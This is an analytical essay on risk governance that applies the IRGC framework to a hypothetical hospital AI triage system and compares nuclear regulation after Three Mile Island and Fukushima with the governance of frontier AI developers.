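# Risk governance for AI: authority, independent oversight, communication and error correction

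## What risk governance is and when a risky technology counts as acceptable

Risk governance is the set of institutions, rules and processes by which a society makes, checks, explains and revises decisions about a risk. It covers who may license a medicine or start a nuclear reactor, who inspects the work, what patients or neighbours are told, and what happens after a mistake. Risk management is the part of governance that involves choosing and carrying out measures to reduce, transfer or accept a risk. A firm can manage many risks by itself, but governance applies when the results affect other people.

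Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body that began work in Geneva in 2003 with the backing of the Swiss government. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a history written partly by people who helped to run the council, reports that the council's founders came from companies, governments and universities and thought that many risks needed more than management. Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart led the work on a general framework, which the council published in 2005 and summarised in a revised version in 2017. The history discloses that the early funders included Swiss agencies, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the energy companies Électricité de France and E.ON. The council moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in 2012 and operated there until 2023, closing after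 it struggled to find further funding.

The framework is still used, although the council no longer exists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed it in 2012 for a proposal on the agency's own approach to risk, and the European Commission uses it as a source for guidance on risk assessment. There is less evidence that it improves decisions. Researchers tested it in short case studies, on subjects from genetically modified organisms to the European gas network. Renn explains in *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* that they were testing whether the framework helps its users cover the relevant issues and develop suitable strategies. A checklist can pass that test without making anybody safer, so the framework is most useful as a list of questions.

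IRGC (2017) defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity or event for something people value. The reference to what people value matters most for governance, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a risk if they value different things.

### The framework at work in a hospital

The framework has four phases: pre-assessment, appraisal, characterisation and evaluation, and management. Communication, stakeholder involvement and attention to context are part of every phase. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department is considering an AI triage system. The software would read a patient's symptoms, vital signs and records on arrival and propose how soon a doctor should see them. Currently, a nurse makes that judgement alone.

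Pre-assessment defines the problem before anyone measures it. With software that rates patients to set their place in a queue, the vendor may see a problem of waiting times, nurses may see a staffing problem, and patients may ask whether a machine should be able to put them at the back. The definition affects which harms are studied. A study of the software's accuracy will miss the harm that follows if nurses stop checking its ratings. IRGC gives the example of the American subprime mortgage crisis, where critics focused on banks and failing regulation and overlooked other causes, such as political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households.

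Appraisal consists of risk assessment and concern assessment. Risk assessment covers the hazard (a rating that is too low), the exposure (how many patients receive ratings) and the vulnerability of those exposed (whether anyone would notice a patient getting worse in the waiting room at night). The hospital could run the software for some months without showing staff its ratings, then compare them with what happened to the patients. Concern assessment uses surveys, focus groups or hearings to find out what people associate with the risk. Patients might worry about their records, and nurses about being blamed when they overrule the software. Both assessments are research, and Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* (2005) reserves direct public involvement at this stage for cases where people have knowledge that would improve the assessment.

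The next phase begins by classifying the risk according to what people know about it. A simple risk has a clear cause and an uncontroversial remedy, such as the seat belt. A risk is complex when its causes are hard to trace, uncertain when data are missing or poor, and ambiguous when people read the same facts differently or disagree about what matters. IRGC recommends routine regulation for simple risks, expert modelling for complex ones, caution and reversible steps for uncertain ones, and open debate for ambiguous ones, with more participants involved at each step. Including too many people can stall decisions, as it could if a hospital held public hearings on every software purchase. Triage software is complex because its effect depends on the nurse who uses it and on the queue of patients, and uncertain because the next update may change how it behaves.

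It is also ambiguous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that among 10,000 patients the nurses alone rate 40 urgent cases too low: 36 among the 9,000 patients who speak the local language and 4 among the 1,000 who need an interpreter, a rate of 0.4% in both groups. With the software, the total falls to 26, with 18 among local speakers and 8 among patients who need an interpreter. The rate has halved to 0.2% for local speakers and doubled to 0.8% for the others. People could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the hospital should go ahead, and more measurement would not settle the disagreement. Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* holds that what society should tolerate "can never be derived from looking at the evidence alone".

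This is the main reason for keeping the people who assess a risk apart from the people who decide about it. IRGC wants separate responsibilities so that both tasks become more objective and accountable. In the hospital example, a director who has promised shorter queues has a motive to want a low error estimate, and a statistician who does not depend on the director can report a high one. But if the statistician also approved the purchase, they would be accepting 4 more missed cases among patients who need an interpreter in exchange for 18 fewer among everyone else, without a mandate to do so or a duty to answer to either group. Assessors may therefore advise on which safeguards would work, but someone else should choose among them.

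Assessment and decision-making are only partly separate. Assessors and decision-makers work together on pre-assessment and on evaluation, because assessors have to know which harms matter and decision-makers have to know how certain the estimates are. The white paper also allows experts to judge acceptability themselves when everyone agrees on the values and the threshold, and only the interpretation of the evidence is unsettled. When people dispute the values, as they do over smoking even though its dangers are well known, the judgement belongs to risk managers and public debate. Choosing what to measure is already a value judgement, and no division of labour removes that difficulty. If the hospital had never recorded who needed an interpreter, the trial would have shown only that missed cases fell from 40 to 26.

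Management means choosing a response and carrying it out. The board could reject the software, require a nurse to confirm every low-urgency rating, or hire more interpreters first. IRGC recommends that regulators plan from the start to learn and revise, an approach called planned adaptive regulation. It combines scheduled reviews, monitoring and funded research. Regulators have used it to set American air-quality standards and to license new medicines in Europe. The hospital could apply it by running a new trial after each software update, keeping a running count of missed cases in each group of patients, and agreeing beforehand on an error rate at which the board would switch the system off.

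The cross-cutting parts apply from the first day. A waiting-room poster announcing the new system is one-way information, which IRGC lists as a typical failure of risk communication. Patients who need an interpreter have a different stake in the decision from everyone else, and they may be the least likely to answer a survey. Context matters too, since the same software poses a different risk in a department with a senior doctor on every shift than in one where a single nurse covers the night.

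Ordinary risk management would have produced most of these measurements and several of the safeguards. Governance adds questions that risk management could have left out: who framed the problem, whether the patients who stood to lose had any say, and who could turn the system off once the hospital depended on it to meet its waiting-time targets.

Writers on AI companies often use the term "risk governance" more narrowly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the decision structure inside a developer: a named owner for each risk, board oversight of senior managers, and an audit function free to challenge decisions. These arrangements are useful, but they are all internal. The framework includes the public in a separate step, deciding how much risk to allow.

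### Four functions for comparing cases

Reactors, aircraft, medicines and AI models differ too much to compare phase by phase. It is easier to compare how they are governed by looking at four functions that any arrangement for a dangerous technology has to perform somehow.

| Function | Question | What it might mean at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of authority | Who may start, limit or stop the activity, and who answers for the result? | A named officer can switch the system off |
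| Independent oversight | Who checks the work without depending on the people they check? | An outside auditor sees the error data and may publish |
| Communication with affected people | Do the people at risk learn about it, and can their response change the decision? | Patients hear about the system early and can ask for a nurse's judgement |
| Error correction | How do mistakes and near misses come to light, and what changes afterwards? | Nurses report wrong ratings without fear of punishment, and the board acts on the reports |

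IRGC does not use this grouping, and another author could reasonably divide the subject differently. Authority, communication and error correction cover failures that IRGC's framework lists by phase, such as risks that no one is legally responsible for, or monitoring whose results never reach the people who review the decision. Independent oversight has its own row because separating assessors from decision-makers does not determine who pays the assessors, who appoints them or who decides whether they can publish.

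The functions also depend on one another. An auditor who finds a fault achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and people stop reporting errors when nothing is done about them. The North Sea herring fishery is a small example of the functions working together. Regulators ignored early signs of low stocks, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. When the signs returned in 1995, the authorities quickly imposed quotas after involving the fishermen in the decision, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. IRGC credits both better knowledge of the fish and attention to the fishermen's concerns, though a single recovery cannot show how much each contributed.

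### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risks

Evaluation places a risk in one of three zones, which risk researchers color like a traffic light on a chart of probability against severity. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable because what remains is so small that nobody needs to reduce it further. In the amber zone, it is tolerable: the activity is worth pursuing for its benefits as long as those responsible keep reducing the risk within reasonable limits. Regulators call this condition ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". In the red zone, the risk is intolerable, and no benefit or safeguard can justify it.

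Most of the technologies that people argue about fall in the amber zone, or at least their defenders place them there. A "tolerable" risk is permitted only as long as the reviews and improvements continue.

People have to decide where to draw the lines on the chart. Officials in the Swiss canton of Basel tried to do this at a round table with industry, administrators, environmentalists and neighbourhood groups, led by a professional mediator. Agreement was hard to reach, and Renn reports that the parties eventually set the lines for a limited time only, on the understanding that standards would tighten as better safety measures became available. Countries also draw the lines differently. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, some governments phased out nuclear power while others continued to support new plants.

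Few thresholds for acceptable risk have been set for AI. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set them, through democratically legitimate processes. Their example is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They found no AI developer that had stated its risk tolerance in such terms. Developers were still setting a tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders could hardly tell what it was. Campos and colleagues offer an illustrative threshold for AI, a cap of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Its units differ from aviation's, but the contrast suggests that the discussion of acceptable AI risk still has far to go.

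### Acceptance and trust

Acceptance of a technology is a fact about people, which polls, votes, use and protest can measure. Acceptability is a judgement about whether the technology deserves acceptance, given its risks, its benefits and how people share them. IRGC confuses the two when it gives the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices with a network connection) as its example of an acceptable risk because users put comfort and convenience ahead of security and privacy. That preference shows that users accept the devices, but acceptability depends partly on whether they understood that an attacker might reach a connected medical device, and whether they had any real alternative.

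The best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour is the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk*. It compared accident deaths with estimates of benefit across a range of activities, assuming that society arrives at acceptable balances by trial, error and correction. Starr found that people put up with risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, roughly a thousand times greater than those from involuntary ones with similar benefits. It is plausible that people tolerate more risk when they choose it, and this matters for AI because a patient who arrives in an ambulance has not chosen the triage software. The factor of a thousand is less credible because it rests on rough estimates of benefit. The method also counts past behaviour as approval, although people may have lived with a hazard because they did not know about it or could not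 afford to move. Starr acknowledged part of this problem, noting that authorities or dogma can distort the acceptance of involuntary risks.

Psychologists instead asked people directly how they judged risks. Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that conflicts over risk do not come from public ignorance or irrationality. His earlier questionnaire studies had found that lay people judge risks by qualities that death statistics leave out. The most important was dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed, and nuclear power scored very high on it. Dread explains how a technology with a good safety record can meet fierce opposition. It is not simply a mistake, because control and fairness are also reasons to judge a technology more or less acceptable.

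In such cases, Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* sensibly gives every group the same right to say what it cares about, including control over its own risks, and does not let economists exclude that concern. It leaves the question of how much an activity harms what the group cares about to people with the skill to measure it.

Trust and trustworthiness can differ in the same way. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trust, but people respond to their impression of these qualities. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarise half a century of research as showing that we trust people whom we see as knowledgeable, honest and similar to ourselves. Similarity is not evidence of competence. A hospital could win trust for its triage software with a video of a well-liked local doctor, without reducing the software's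 error rate.

Trust is also easier to lose than to gain. Slovic asked students how various imaginary news items about the management of a nuclear plant would affect their trust, and bad news affected it much more than good news. One likely reason is that accidents are visible, whereas a year of safe operation is hardly news. Only one of the favourable items raised trust substantially. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down, which gave people power as well as information. The students were responding to hypothetical events, so real ones might affect trust differently.

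Later studies qualify the asymmetry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, again found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones, but it also emphasized the role of respondents' existing beliefs. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), on nuclear power and the food supply, found that initial trust also shaped how people responded to new information. A trusted institution may therefore survive a failure that would ruin a distrusted one, even if the distrusted one is more competent.

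An organisation that sees opposition as its problem may be tempted to make acceptance the goal and spend its money on public relations. IRGC comes close to this when it discusses cognitive biases. It treats doubts about driverless cars as a bias and advises industry and regulators to explain more clearly why the cars can be safer. That advice may be right if the cars are safer, but as a general policy it turns communication into persuasion, and nobody is left listening for well-founded doubts.

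Six days before an earthquake struck the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, officials met scientists from a national risk commission in the hope of reassuring residents, who had felt weeks of minor shocks. According to IRGC, the scientists described uncertain evidence. The authorities then told people to stay calm and said the scientists had concluded that no major earthquake was impending. This message was designed to calm residents, and it left out the uncertainty they needed to know about to decide for themselves where to sleep. A court later convicted the commission's members of manslaughter, but judges overturned that ruling in November 2015.

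One precaution is therefore to ask whether the answers to a consultation could have changed the decision. Another is to judge safety and trust on separate evidence, using accident and error rates for safety, and polls, votes and patterns of use for trust. A rise in trust is good news only if there is independent reason to think the institution has earned it.

### What other industries can and cannot show

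Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have decades of experience with these problems, and AI has far less, so it is natural to borrow from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics object that the two fields are too different, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy.

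Hatz answers that the analogy is useful even if the resemblance isn't close. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, widens the range of proposals that people will take seriously, and provides warnings. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to some of the literature, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead are likely to be rejected for the same reason.

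This defence works for concepts, ideas and warnings. It does not support the stronger claim that an arrangement which worked for reactors will work for AI, though people who call for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, often have something like that in mind. Most of the analyses in the review caution against direct copying. Hatz also passes on two objections to historical argument in general: there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with different institutions to see what would have changed. A third problem is selection. Disasters and scandals leave inquiries and archives, while arrangements that quietly work leave much less, so a set of famous cases is weak evidence of how often a given arrangement succeeds.

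A comparison can still show that an arrangement is possible, how it broke down, and which conditions it relied on. AI often fails to meet those conditions in four respects.

AI changes so fast that a new model can make an earlier risk calculation obsolete within months, according to *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It recommends looking to finance for ways to handle fast-moving risks, and suggests that nuclear plants have little to offer here because their technology changes slowly. This is fair advice on techniques inside a company. But the commentary also points out that most risk management developed to protect a particular person or firm, and methods from finance won't help much in deciding what makes a danger acceptable to outsiders. The nuclear industry has had more practice with that question.

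A power station has neighbours and a medicine has patients, so a regulator knows roughly whom to inform and consult. But AI has many uses, and the commentary lists harms ranging from abusive images to biological weapons, some of which would affect everyone. Communication with affected people is much easier to organise for a specific use, such as triage in one hospital, than for the general-purpose model underneath it.

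AI is also easy to copy. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, others can duplicate them and run the model elsewhere. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear parallel, and that even specialised AI chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. The power to stop an activity is straightforward to exercise over a reactor but may be ineffective once a model's weights are released, so for AI the allocation of authority matters most before release.

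Finally, AI has few measured failure rates. Aviation can work to a limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours because aircraft fly many comparable hours and investigators count the failures. Campos and colleagues found that AI developers' safety policies generally lacked even semi-quantitative estimates of risk. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, and nobody wants the worst harms to happen often enough to measure their rate. Failure rates are easier to measure for narrower systems, since a driverless car has miles and collisions to count, and the hospital's triage software has patients and missed cases.

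## Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1954, Congress legalized commercial nuclear power in the United States and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to the *History* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over safety regulation, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. The two jobs conflict whenever a safety rule would delay a reactor or raise its cost. An agency that has both jobs settles the conflict internally, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to safety.

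Critics in the 1960s charged that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was too lenient on radiation limits, reactor design and the location of plants. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the AEC that year, and the NRC opened as the safety regulator on 19 January 1975. A second new agency took over the AEC's research and development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to the official historians Wellock and Boyle (2025).

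### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Worried that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor's core suffered severe damage.

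Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. One member lived in Middletown, the town nearest the plant. *The Need for Change* (1979), the commission's report, estimated that the radiation would have a negligible effect on physical health. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

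Officials made that stress worse. The utility played down the accident on the first day, and later that week NRC officials wrongly warned that a hydrogen bubble might explode inside the reactor. Public confidence in the industry and the NRC fell, although the containment had held in most of the radiation.

The Kemeny Commission agreed with other investigations that the operators had turned a minor fault into a major accident, but it also asked why they were so badly prepared. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had learned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off their emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission found the same pattern inside the NRC, where staff raised safety issues and studied them without settling them or telling the people who needed to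 know.

The NRC could also postpone difficult questions by labelling a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants. It could then license each plant without solving the problem. The Three Mile Island reactor still had unresolved safety issues at the time of the accident, 13 months after the NRC gave it an operating licence. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

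The 1974 reform had therefore changed the structure of nuclear regulation more than the attitudes of the regulators. A serving NRC commissioner told the Kemeny Commission that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The Kemeny Commission also thought that the rules had become so long and complex that companies confused compliance with safety.

The Kemeny Commission's main proposal for the NRC was to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, but the NRC kept all five positions. The utilities adopted another of the commission's recommendations, that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence.

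### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within months of the Three Mile Island accident. They fund and oversee it, and it has no legal power over them, but they gave it enough authority to press individual members for change. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this combination unique.

INPO's work begins with an inspection, in which a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities visits a plant, watches how people work and compares what it sees with INPO's performance objectives. These objectives go beyond the NRC's legal minimum, and each utility decides how to meet them. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months around 1990 and about every 24 months by 2010.

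Each plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5 based on the team's findings. The public does not see the grade, but other chief executives do. They meet several times a year and must attend when plant evaluations are on the agenda, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about some of its coal-fired units.

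A bad grade also costs a plant money, because INPO sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that considers the grades when it sets premiums. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective*, an opinion piece hostile to the NRC, that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Liability law gives utilities another reason to watch one another. The Price-Anderson Act caps what the industry must pay for a nuclear accident, but every reactor owner must contribute if the damage exceeds the cover held by the plant where it happened.

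Between inspections, INPO collects reports of faults and near misses, picks out those that could happen elsewhere and warns all its members, a step that failed before Three Mile Island.

The NRC backs these arrangements with its power to inspect, fine and shut down plants. In 1990 it began to require its resident inspectors to read INPO's evaluations and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. The inspectors may not keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. INPO officials told Congress's auditors that publishing the evaluations would make staff less candid, and that a utility worried about its reputation would aim for the legal minimum (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991).

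The argument is plausible, but secrecy also kept safety information from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved relief valves with faulty settings at three plants. The utilities knew about the problem, but people living near other plants with the same valves received no notice that those plants might have it too. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices whether or not INPO had issued its own.

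INPO gives up much communication with affected people in order to correct errors, though both are among the four functions of risk governance. It may make plants safer, but it gives people who live nearby little evidence that the plants can be trusted.

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

American reactors have become much more reliable. According to industry figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Reactors generated a little over half of their maximum possible output in 1980 and now generate about 90%. Output measures reliability and only indirectly safety, though a plant that breaks down less often also needs its emergency systems less often.

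In its assessments for 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the highest of five performance categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The NRC reported that the other five each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. These are good results, but the ratings do little to distinguish between plants because nearly all reactors are in the top category.

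INPO's contribution to this is difficult to measure because every US nuclear utility joined, which leaves no comparison group, and the NRC changed its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning in the same years. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a greater regulatory focus on the largest risks, without separating their effects.

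Individual cases suggest that INPO needed the NRC. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the company that ran it, and the company's top executives left the following year. Peer pressure had more effect once the government's shutdown order was costing the company money every day.

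Reviews of management can also miss faulty equipment. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC spotted a weakness in the backup water supply in 1979 and recommended another pump, but gave the utility time to consider alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before anyone had installed the pump, a series of failures disabled the system. The NRC had inspected the plant's management in 1984 without detecting the danger. According to GAO, the NRC had cut such inspections from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO's evaluations were similar. In 2002, workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

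INPO probably deserves substantial credit for spreading lessons between plants and getting chief executives to pay attention. But it has always operated alongside a regulator that could close a plant, so the evidence does not show that industry self-regulation made reactors safe.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan still had the conflict of interest that the United States had tried to remove in 1974. Its safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power.

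On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactors shut down as designed, but the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems. Radioactive material in a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so, without cooling, the fuel melted in three reactors. The authorities evacuated an estimated 160,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

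The Japanese parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician. In July 2012 the inquiry concluded that the accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut all power to the plant, yet the regulator never made TEPCO protect against one. The regulator had also learned of American measures for keeping reactors cool after a terrorist attack but did not pass them on to Japanese utilities. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

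This was regulatory capture, and it happened largely because TEPCO knew more about its reactors than the officials who supervised them. The officials relied on the company to tell them which rules were practical. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that describes a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with the rules. Separating the regulator from the ministry would not have been enough to end that habit. The NRC was already a separate agency when Three Mile Island melted down, and it had overlooked warnings too.

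Japan replaced the regulator in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. It is administratively under the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The law also limits its staff's ability to return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority applies its new standards to old reactors as well as new ones, which the AEC and the early NRC had been reluctant to do.

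The new authority has used its powers. It barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures, and in 2024 it rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might lie beneath it. In January 2026 it suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner disclosed that staff might have chosen earthquake data improperly. However, a 2023 law reduced the authority's powers by moving control over how long reactors may operate to the economy ministry. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change.

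Japan has been slow to restart its reactors. It had 54 before the Fukushima accident and none running between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2025, utilities had restarted 14. TEPCO restarted its first reactor since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in January 2026.

For years after the accident, polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found that opponents of restarts clearly outnumbered supporters. In February 2023, 51% were in favour and 42% against, the first majority in favour since 2011. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the shift may reflect electricity bills as much as confidence in the new regulator. A survey published in 2025 by Niigata, the prefecture that hosts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, supports that reading. About 60% of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running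 the plant, even though the regulator had approved the company.

### The NRC and the White House

In 2012 the NRC responded to Fukushima by ordering American plants to prepare for floods and earthquakes worse than their designs assumed. Plants with reactors like Fukushima's also had to install stronger vents to release dangerous pressure. The industry opposed adding filters to those vents because of the cost, and in 2015 the commissioners decided not to require them. Their final rule of 2019 dropped a draft requirement that emergency equipment withstand newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. The majority said the requirement failed the NRC's cost-benefit test, and some members of Congress objected. The NRC's independence from the White House did not protect it from charges of giving way to industry.

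Since then, politicians have pressed the NRC to license reactors faster. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement and make its reviews more predictable. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review, and in May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to law. The commission was back to five members by the end of the year.

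Supporters argue that the NRC has guarded against unlikely dangers while ignoring the consequences of not building reactors, including pollution from other power stations. They add that voters can hold a president to account but not a commissioner. The Kemeny Commission had also found that leadership by five people blurred responsibility, but it wanted a single administrator to head an independent agency, overseen by a committee.

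Opponents reply that the White House now both promotes and regulates nuclear power, as the AEC once did. A May 2025 order set a goal of having ten large new reactors under construction by 2030, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy*. A commissioner who can be dismissed for slowing a project has a reason to approve it. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, also oversees and authorises some experimental reactors, including one that the company Oklo is building in Idaho.

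The objection seems stronger than the defence. Congress can speed up a slow agency with deadlines, money and clearer standards, as it began to do in 2024, without anyone needing the power to dismiss a commissioner over a decision. There is no evidence yet that the changes have made plants less safe, and assessments for 2025 remained good under them. But serious accidents are so rare that accident figures would take decades to show a decline in safety. NRC staff have also reviewed the agency's routine inspections in response to the May order, so a change in inspection results may partly reflect a change in what inspectors examine.

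### Numerical targets and who must meet them

Regulators also try to say how safe a reactor should be. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports an American figure of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and a French figure ten times stricter. The paper describes the American figure as a requirement, but under NRC policy it is a goal. The NRC's legal duty is to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. Britain relies less on numbers and more on the ALARP condition, which requires each operator to show that further risk reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

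Across 94 reactors, the American figure would allow about one core-damage accident a century on average. The safety record cannot show whether the industry meets it. About 100 reactors have run for the 47 years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown. That is about 4,700 reactor-years, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one meltdown in about 1,600 reactor-years.

Engineers therefore estimate the risk by modelling it. They list events that could start an accident, trace what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power about five times in a million years. Now suppose a flood cuts the outside power and disables both generators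 once in 1,000 years. The true risk is about 200 times higher than the first estimate, because the model left out the flood.

For that reason, regulators also require operators to show that a plant would survive certain severe accidents, however unlikely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that nuclear regulators use both methods, the first to rank risks and the second to guarantee a minimum level of safety.

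Under a numerical safety standard, the regulator and the operator also have separate responsibilities. The regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, the operator has to prove that its plant meets the standard, and the regulator checks the proof. If the operator leaves flooding out of its risk model, the model is wrong, and a regulator that accepts it without asking about floods has failed as well. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* places primary responsibility for safety on the licence holder.

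AI has no equivalent yet. Developers test what a model can do, but Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability is only a source of risk. A test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack without showing how many people would try one or how much damage they would do. Reactor designers can also use physics to predict how a reactor's parts will behave, whereas AI developers train models on data and cannot fully explain the result. Developers therefore cannot easily guarantee that a model will withstand even one specified danger.

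The division of responsibility is unsettled too. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should model the risks, independent experts should audit the models, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to model large-scale risks. But unless someone else sets the limit, a developer that calculates its own risk also decides whether that risk is acceptable.

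### Whether AI developers could build an INPO

INPO relied on four conditions: few firms, a shared reputation, a strong regulator and agreed measures of good performance. The AI industry best meets the first condition. INPO had 26 or 27 member utilities, and fewer companies than that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. But INPO included every American reactor owner, while an AI group based in one country would leave out foreign competitors.

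AI companies only partly share a reputation. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, and in 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one may gain when another fails. Kierans and colleagues warn that this competition rewards speed over safety. A common liability fund modeled on Price-Anderson could give developers a financial reason to inspect one another, although a cap on what they pay would leave victims of a larger disaster uncompensated.

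The regulator is harder to replace. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported that a US presidential commission considered INPO as a model for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but only as a supplement to government oversight. According to Petroleum News, the commission also thought the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying compromised its role in setting safety standards. An AI version of INPO would therefore need to be separate from the industry's lobbyists and backed by a public authority that could stop a dangerous project.

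AI developers also lack agreed measures for grading one another. In the nuclear industry, a visiting engineer can recognise a badly run control room, and an unplanned shutdown counts as the same event at every plant. AI developers could still copy INPO's system for sharing faults and near misses, which doesn't require grades. Saarinen (2026) goes further in *Invisible Risk*, using a study of the Chernobyl disaster to recommend mandatory incident reporting for AI.

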